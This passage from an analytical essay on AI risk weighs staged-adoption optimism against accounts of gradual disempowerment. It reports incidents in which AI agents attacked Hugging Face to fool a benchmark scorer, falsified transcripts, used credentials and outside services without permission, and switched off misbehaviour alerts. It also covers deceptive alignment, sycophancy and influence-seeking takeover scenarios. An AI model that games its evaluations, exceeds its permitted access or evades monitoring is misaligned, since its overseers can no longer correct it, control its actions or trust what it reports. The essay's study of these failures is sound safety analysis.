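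Adding up the losses can also hide the fact that some are permanent. Obermeyer and colleagues note that patients with severe diabetes risk catastrophic complications if they do not lower their blood sugar. If a health system passes over one of these patients and their kidneys fail, choosing a better target the next year will not reverse the damage.

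## Accidents that are noticed and repaired

The hospital software could pass over sick patients without anyone noticing, because the figures its owners watched looked good. Accidents are easier to notice, and Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their optimism on this. They expect AI systems with badly chosen goals to fail in small, visible ways, and people to repair or discard them before trusting them with much power.

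### The argument from staged adoption

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story with a more ordinary example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organizations let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a robot with this little common sense would never get access to the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution is a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology.

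Their evidence comes partly from software that predicts what people will do, for example to judge criminal or insurance risk. They found about 50 such uses, and most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as far as was safe at each stage. The companies that took more risks did worse commercially. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had the best safety record.

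The argument assumes that a flaw will show up while the system is still doing minor work, and that this work will resemble the important work that comes later. It also assumes that the organization will respond by fixing the system or withholding power from it, and that no failure along the way will be too severe for people to recover from.

If a system makes a certain mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A wider release of 100,000 tasks will produce about ten such mistakes and so expose the flaw. That is acceptable if each mistake means a wasted trip to the store, but not if a single mistake can black out a city. These figures also assume that the mistake is equally likely in both settings. A longer trial won't help if the system behaves well only when someone is testing it.

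Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testing can miss problems that look obvious afterwards. The developers of Sydney, an early Bing chatbot, evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither product was used for anything very consequential, so the public release in effect served as a trial.

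They also list ways their optimism about accidents could be wrong. Competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety for longer than usual. A company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before it suffers in the market, for instance if one AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. Or an agent from an obscure developer might escape and copy itself.

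The systems that most resemble the paperclip maximizer are agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a single objective over a long period. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this design is notorious for going wrong, and they cite the boat that circled for points, but they think such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. This is plausible for errands, because a robot that ignored everything except speed would soon be stopped by shopkeepers, police or locked doors. The boat could circle forever only because nothing in its game stopped it. Their claim is a judgement rather than an experimental result, though, and whether it holds depends heavily on which obstacles an agent can get past.

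### Systems that pass their tests and developers who hurry

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this picture of cautious organizations. Two days before the group began writing, X had released an update to its chatbot, Grok. The developers had told Grok to avoid political correctness, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Grok was the kind of over-literal system that should have failed an early test, but it reached the public because nobody had checked the update.

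Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that Grok was only a chatbot and that its failure was quickly noticed. The AI Futures Project argues more broadly that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can simply open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

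Narayanan and Kapoor think these figures are misleading because they record only whether people use AI at all. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure too, because one short session can shape a major decision. This objection is fairly strong here, because staged adoption needs someone to decide when a system is ready for more important work, and doctors who consult a chatbot on their own have skipped that decision.

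The group also thinks the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model internally as soon as they have built it, with few of the legal and organizational delays that slow adoption in a hospital. Competition also gives them a reason to cut testing short.

More worryingly, a capable system might pass a test because it recognizes what the test rewards. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this as deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during evaluation and early use, then does harm once it has enough power. If so, good test results become less reassuring as systems become more capable, because a more capable system may also be better at working out what its testers want to see. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about whether its employees are spies even if its computer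 security is good.

The group would like many chances to learn from mistakes, but it wants people to prepare in case they get "exactly one chance" at the biggest risk.

### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and say developers should look for it before and after release. They point out that developers have an advantage over a system because they can examine its insides, and that progress in AI also improves the tools for detecting deception.

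They also don't want safety to depend on whether a model is honest. A company that can't tell whether its bookkeeper is honest can still require a second signature on large payments. Similarly, an operator can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. There are also defences outside the AI system, such as better security at the banks and power companies that a rogue system might attack.

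The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls belong in a safety plan, and that they might even work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Its main disagreement with them is about how capable AI will become. It expects much more capable systems, and sees controls mainly as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level. It also doubts that AI defenders will help if they are misaligned, since they might collude with the systems they are supposed to stop.

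### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

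Part of the testing relied on nearly the same proxy as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, but a model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval. OpenAI's other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the ones required before a release measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results and released the update.

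OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

This mostly fits what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The flaw was soon obvious, the company reversed the update, and it promised to test for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release. The company could reverse the update easily because it still had the old model and the new one did nothing to prevent its replacement.

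But the results of the small trial, which should have caught the problem, favoured the update. The flaw became clear only after general release, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many of them now asked for deeply personal advice. For those people, ChatGPT was no longer a low-stakes product, although nobody had decided to give it a higher-stakes role. Restoring the old model couldn't undo any decisions they had made on bad advice, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many such decisions there were.

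Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it intended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second, much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the outside world. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

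OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

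Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. Fortune (2026) had initially reported that the agents intended to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers and spent days looking for ways around this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers on the first day.

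This is proxy exploitation on a large scale, and it complicates the claim that such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous. The agents were remarkably ineffective in one way, since they worked for days to overcome an obstacle that didn't exist, but they were also dangerous, because that work caused the damage. Their coordinated effort looked little like the erratic industrial accidents that Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors predict. The incident also suggests that stricter tests can increase harm, because the agents did more damage than they would have done if they had expected a lenient scorer.

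The evidence about deception is mixed. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents had deliberately falsified parts of more than 7 percent of the transcripts, the records of what they did. But the falsifications that the investigators saw were small experiments and easy to notice, and the agents seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer and rarely people. The investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about looking inside a system. However, they needed AI tools to get through the material and described those tools as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity.

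OpenAI noticed the attack late. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). By then the attack had been over for six days, so OpenAI's detection didn't stop it. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why.

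The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers and exposed some private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging system. OpenAI said that the attack did not affect customer data or the availability of services. But the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and Greenblatt notes that the compromise continued after 13 July. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that the agents had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that part of the incident.

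OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. The failure appeared early in a milder form, as the staged-adoption argument predicts, but this didn't prevent the serious version.

### Pauses and further incidents

OpenAI halted development of its models after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. In the September incident, an internal model in training consulted an outside chatbot without permission while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. According to *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen, which caused confusion, and the run continued for about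 two and a half hours.

| Incident | Began | OpenAI noticed | Ended or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | About 29 April |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19 July | By 13 July, before OpenAI noticed |
| Use of an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | About two and a half hours after human review began |

The improvement from July to September is large, though one model consulting a chatbot is a much smaller event than hundreds of agents attacking a company. The September case also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor want several layers of defence. The monitoring worked but the circuit breaker failed, so the outcome depended on people working out what to do.

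*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two more incidents, both from the summer, that came to light around the same time. Agents gathering data from the US Department of Education found and used developer keys, although they collected only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

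Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, OpenAI cut its research models off from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar use of AI, to find weaknesses before a less controlled system can exploit them.

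On 21 October, after the pause began, OpenAI revealed that agents working on coding tasks had weakened or switched off alerts in the internal system that monitors for misbehaviour, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026). A day later, METR and Redwood announced that a review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

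On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI was uncertain of the cause but suspected training meant to address a different problem, in which models follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that earlier incidents had gone further than they first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). In November, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* described agents from Meta, xAI and Google that had tried to get private data or acted without permission. In one case, the security company NewCore counted 31 attempts in five days by two xAI agents to open applications on its employees' accounts. One user had told an agent four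 times not to act on its own. None of the attempts succeeded. NewCore sells protection against such agents, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the attempts.

### Contained harm and repeated failure

Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that people noticed these failures, that the known harm was limited and that organizations responded. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work, let in outside investigators and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. About a dozen American states have sued the company, and California, which cites the July attack in its complaint, is seeking civil penalties. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous industries to improve when companies have to pay for the harm they cause, and lawsuits are one way to make them pay.

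Their critics can reply that the worst of these accidents happened during a test. Staged adoption treats testing as the safe stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. But a test of hacking ability needs a system that can hack, so it can't begin with harmless work the way a robot can begin with errands. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had not released, so customers, regulators and cautious hospital managers had no chance to reject it before it did damage.

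Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that the faults were ordinary. OpenAI had not isolated the agents properly or watched them closely enough, and the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor recommends remedies for both. This is a reasonable reply for the July attack, but repeated incidents weaken it. Two months after the attack, with far more attention on the problem, a model still got out and an automatic shutdown failed.

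The shorter detection times are encouraging, but they cover only failures that someone detected. If agents can switch off alerts or hide their actions, the most important failures may be missing from the record, and nobody knows how many went undetected.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI has repaired. Cutting off internet access removes an opportunity to misbehave, but it doesn't show whether a model would misbehave if it regained access. Luo and colleagues had this problem on a small scale when they deleted a leaked answer and an agent found another copy. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. Such a full investigation could take weeks or months, and OpenAI resumed training after 11 days.

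The incidents provide the least evidence on whether every failure will be recoverable. All of them have been so far, but more capable systems could do more damage before anyone stopped them. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the post about the boat and now runs Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and others in the field may think his forecast exaggerated. But an investigator of the July attack, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

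## Gradual erosion of human influence

The attack on Hugging Face had a date and a victim, so people could investigate it and demand repairs. Gradual erosion may never produce an event like that. Christiano, Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh all describe how people could lose influence over their society through steps that seem tolerable at the time. But they attribute the loss to different causes, and a remedy for one cause may do little about another.

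### How measurable goals could take over

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 as a story in two parts. Part I begins with a campaign that wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. The campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because they can't quickly measure whether they helped. They need to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

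Today people steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects this to lose influence as it competes with reasoning that trial and error has improved for measurable goals. This can happen without people becoming any less thoughtful. For example, a voter may reason as well as ever while the messages that reach him get better at changing his vote.

Christiano expects companies that pursue profit to rely more and more on manipulation, theft and control of their regulators. In his scenario, investors who try to do good with their money end up with advisers who persuade them that they are having an effect. Legislators pass laws that seem to solve problems but make those problems harder for the public to see.

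For a while, people notice these failures and improve the proxies. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people hand them to systems that also learn by trial and error and need a measurable goal. For example, a regulator might use AI to reduce manipulation and judge it by the number of complaints, which a manipulative system could also lower. In the end, millions of systems with simple goals work against any large reform.

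Christiano thinks informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the pressures would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Voters might sense a problem and back populist reforms, but he doubts these would be well aimed.

The early steps have some support. For example, Twitter's ranked feed favoured political tweets that users said they didn't want. The later steps are much more speculative, and one reason to doubt them is Hanson's argument that losses to badly supervised agents tend to stay proportionate. Part I also requires AI to remain much better at persuading Bob than at helping him think. If AI systems became good at checking campaign claims and explaining Alice's record, human reasoning would improve too. Christiano does not rule this out. His story describes what happens if researchers fail to solve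 intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want.

### Why Christiano's account can end abruptly

Part II concerns systems that seek influence. Christiano includes anything that tends to expand its own reach, such as a corrupt bureaucrat or a company obsessed with growth. Training keeps the AI systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to score well because high scores lead to a wider role. Its developers would therefore see the same results from it as from a system that shared their aims.

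Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals make influence useful, and few of them match what developers intend, so influence-seeking might be common. But training changes a system gradually, and it might arrive at roughly the right goal before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He considered it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers seriously tried to prevent it.

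Influence-seeking systems could be hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. People can catch a deceptive system only if they have information it lacks, and once AI can outthink them, they have to use AI to look for deception. The AI systems they use come from the same kind of training, so they may seek influence as well.

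At first, these systems gain influence by doing useful work. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company steals money. Christiano worried that if people became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that prompted a serious response. The Hugging Face attack may have been such a failure.

Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system does better by cooperating, but after that point it may do better by securing influence in the aftermath of a breakdown. Christiano expects this breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, the disruption puts others into conditions that their training never covered, and those fail too. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people trying to rebuild would face powerful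 systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

Another version involves no visible disaster. Military leaders issue an order one day and nothing happens, because their forces depend on automated systems they no longer control. Their attempts to regain control run into the same problem. On AXRP, Christiano added that almost all the "people" doing anything by then would be AI systems that didn't want the change reversed.

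Christiano's view is therefore only partly gradual. Dependence builds slowly, but people may then lose control in what he calls a "rapid phase transition". A later review of *What failure looks like* compares Part II to the "treacherous turn", an idea from the abrupt view in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In Christiano's version, the turn happens piecemeal, in many systems across society. Even the slow build-up depends on AI improving slowly enough for companies and governments to adopt it widely. If progress is too fast for that, he expects something closer to the familiar sudden takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside a single AI laboratory.

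### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions instead of AI systems. They argue that companies, governments and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create its ideas and pass them on.

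Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing people's work and 20 percent from taxing automated businesses. A long general strike threatens most of its income. If automation reverses those shares, the same strike threatens only a fifth of it, and the government can more easily wait it out. The strikers have the same legal rights and may be just as determined, but they have lost most of their leverage.

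The closest real example in Kulveit and colleagues is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by natural resources such as oil. Such a government needs less from its taxpayers and often gives them less say. One commenter wished the paper had more evidence this concrete. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens for revenue. Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals, police and army, though, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that could do all of these jobs.

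The process can happen without a plan or a hostile AI. Managers and officials face pressure to replace people wherever machines are cheaper or better, and those who refuse eventually lose out to those who don't. *Position*, the 2025 conference version of the paper, explains why a loss in one area makes the others worse. People might try to use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation have reason to spend some of those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they can automate further and will have more money to spend on influence. AI may also give governments unusual power over what citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organize.

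In this account, a proxy can get worse even though nobody has changed it or begun to game it. Economic growth has been a reasonable proxy for human welfare partly because it required healthy, educated and fairly willing people. If machines can produce growth without such people, growth becomes a worse proxy. A finance minister who sensibly relied on growth figures for 30 years could then badly misjudge welfare by continuing to rely on them.

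### Damage that accumulates until something breaks

Kasirzadeh calls the sudden kind of existential risk "decisive" and her alternative "accumulative". In the decisive case, one superintelligent system affects every important part of society and accelerates in a single direction. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few parts of society, and the disturbances interact. She compares this to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a large total. Society may partly recover from individual setbacks yet still become more fragile overall.

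Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Deepfakes have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible, and criminals break into homes through connected refrigerators and mirrors. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Governments have proposed a universal basic income but can't pass the taxes to fund it. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies.

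An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation has already weakened. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

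The attack does so much damage because society has lost resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 10, and each year's problems lower that capacity by 0.5, even after repairs. It would survive a shock of size 6 in the first year but not after nine years, when its capacity has dropped to 5.5. The final shock doesn't have to be unusually large, and anyone who studied it alone would miss most of the cause. Here, repairs that restored an extra 0.5 each year would prevent the collapse.

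Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Irreversibility is the weakest part of her case, because the pandemic shows that a disruption can spread around the world but not that recovery would be impossible, and most economies did recover.

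She also acknowledges that researchers still need to build and validate models of how these feedback loops interact, and don't know which early signs would show that a threshold is near. Her scenario illustrates a mechanism, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, share her concern about slow harms but doubt that these would be existential. They also object to her reliance on hostile actors. The objection is fair, since her scenario includes bioterrorists and the attack on the grids. However, the job losses and the concentration of wealth don't require an attacker, and a severe solar storm could also black out a continent. Her mechanism could work without hostile actors, although it would then depend more on chance.

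### What obedient AI would prevent

These accounts depend on different things going wrong. The table lists some of their main steps and whether each would still occur if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

| Step | Account | Does it need a flawed proxy? | If every system obeyed its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with cheaper AI | Kulveit and colleagues | No | Still happens, because owners want lower costs |
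| Governments depend less on citizens' taxes and labour | Kulveit and colleagues | No | Still happens |
| AI-made content crowds out human culture | Kulveit and colleagues | Only where systems chase a measure such as engagement | Still happens if platforms or audiences choose it |
| Leaders treat growth as proof that people are doing well | Kulveit and colleagues; Christiano | Yes, but the flaw is in the leaders' own measure | Still happens |
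| Companies manipulate customers to raise profit | Christiano, Part I | Yes, because profit stands in for value to customers | Still happens where owners accept it |
| Systems seek influence and stop cooperating | Christiano, Part II | Yes, or some other failure of training | Does not happen |
| Attackers use AI to shut down power grids | Kasirzadeh | No | Still happens, because the attackers have obedient systems too |
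| Errors spread between connected systems | Kasirzadeh | Not necessarily | Still happens, because an obedient system can make mistakes |

Making AI systems obedient would prevent the abrupt ending of Christiano's story, but little else. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent the gradual loss of human influence, and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it. The commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also describes current technical plans as necessary but not sufficient.

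A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objected that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that "corrigible" AI would solve. Researchers use the word in several senses, and the reader specifically excluded Christiano's. Broadly, a corrigible system helps people keep the ability to correct it, which takes more than following orders. If the system also warned people when they were giving up too much control, it could interrupt the process early. But much depends on whom the system helps. A corrigible system that belongs to a factory owner can keep the owner fully in charge while the workers lose their jobs and bargaining power.

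### Resistance and reversal

In all three accounts, people do rather little to protect themselves. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this his main objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include only feedback that worsens the risk and leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it.

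Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organize against it whether or not AI was the real cause, just as customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the rural labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He also sees early signs of resistance to AI in hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and union campaigns by American screenwriters. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than earlier groups.

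He expects the results to vary by country. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers and may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI directly. Some people may grow up attached to AI. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Others may come to resent AI for limiting their freedom. He imagines these "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" becoming political enemies.

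Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which society's reaction to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. This reaction could come before the technology and even prevent it from arriving. A forecast of disempowerment might then turn out to be wrong because it frightened people into acting.

The criticism is largely right that the two papers give resistance little emphasis, but it overstates how much they omit. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, though governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. In their most extreme outcome, people have as little say as cattle on an industrial farm. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether resistance will work.

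Jedlička's precedents don't settle that. He accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the power looms and threshing machines stayed. Later labour movements achieved much more, but they could stop production by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this source of power. A screenwriters' strike would matter much less if studios no longer needed human writers. This suggests that resistance has the best chance before automation has gone very far.

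Differences between countries are a stronger point in his favour. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, which becomes less likely if some large societies take another route. A country that kept people in charge would also give everyone else a comparison, making decline elsewhere easier to see. The obvious reply is Christiano's worry that a cautious country would fall behind. The outcome then depends on how large an advantage countries gain by removing people from control, which nobody has measured.

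Jedlička concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and so delay change for decades or lock in a society's path permanently. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI that is cleverer than people. He doesn't rule out disempowerment or an AI takeover, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model. It gives reasons to expect a more turbulent path, which could make the outcome better or worse.

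### Whether AI advisers would sound the alarm

A different objection is that people with good AI advisers would see the decline coming. In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic argued that developers will probably be able to stop their systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements. People could then ask an AI where current trends lead and get an honest answer. In the critic's view, handing over all real power would be so obviously bad that almost everyone, from voters to executives, would know not to do it. An organization's leaders would also want the AI systems that run it to be honest with them. If a few organizations went astray, the others could take them to court, and if society as a whole was heading for disaster, people could vote to change course.

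The critic was not very confident of this, mainly because they saw perhaps a 20 percent chance that AI capable of replacing people would scheme against humans. They also thought AI was more likely to concentrate power in a few human hands than to disempower everyone.

This is a strong objection to the idea that people would fail to notice. It also challenges a central claim in Part I of Christiano's story, that investors' advisers would deceive them. If the advisers are honest, that part of the story fails. But the objection is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who think people might understand the problem and still be unable to stop it.

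Suppose ten competing companies could each cut costs by 20 percent by replacing their human managers with AI. An honest adviser tells each chief executive that if all ten automate, people will lose much of their influence over the economy, but that if only one refuses, it will probably go bankrupt. Every executive may regret the overall result and still decide to automate. Knowing the consequences doesn't change the decision, but a law binding all ten companies would.

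The critic answers that people can vote for such a law. This works as long as votes still decide what governments do, so timing matters. If advisers give a clear warning while governments still need workers and taxpayers, the adviser objection is persuasive. If the warning stays ambiguous until governments no longer need them, it may come too late. Citizens also need access to capable AI. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI powerful enough to organize an effective protest, and that they will keep the most capable models for themselves.

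Relying on an adviser can also cost people some of their power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical model of one person and one adviser, with an index of how much the person has lost by time $t$:

$$Dis_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}]$$

The first term is the value the person could have achieved without an adviser, judged by their original goals. The second is the expected value of the results of their current behavior, judged by the same goals. If someone could have reached 60 alone and can expect 50 after relying on the adviser, the index is 10. If good advice raises the expected value to 75, the index is −15, which means the person has gained.

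The model also measures how much the person can still secure through their own choices. Under certain assumptions, this amount shrinks as the adviser gains influence, even if the person's goals never change. In the example, the person with good advice might expect 75 but reach only 40 if the advice stopped or turned bad. The advice makes them better off but also more dependent. A society with excellent advisers could be in the same position, and it would have little reason to complain until something went wrong. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser gradually changes what the person wants, which could be even harder to notice.

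### Attempts to measure the erosion

The best direct evidence concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents the first systematic, large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. It defines disempowerment partly by how inaccurate a person's beliefs about reality are. In some conversations, assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to follow the scripts word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority over them.

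In data from users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time. The researchers don't know why. The assistants may have changed, or people may have begun to bring them more personal problems. Users who leave feedback may not be typical, and a conversation with the potential to disempower someone doesn't necessarily harm them.

Even a clear rise would be little evidence about people's influence over the economy or the state. Someone can follow an AI's advice about a divorce exactly and still do work that an employer needs and have a vote that a politician wants. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people who may have accurate beliefs and make every decision independently, but have no influence on an economy that no longer needs their work. A study of conversations would not detect that loss of influence.

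Measuring a whole society's loss of influence requires a definition, and researchers have only begun to agree on one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. Permanent disempowerment requires both a low number and the loss of every realistic means of regaining influence. The second condition matters because two societies could both be at 0.3 when only one of them can still change course. The scale is conceptual shorthand, however, and it doesn't settle how influence is shared, so a society in which one person decides everything might get the same score as one in which everyone has a modest say.

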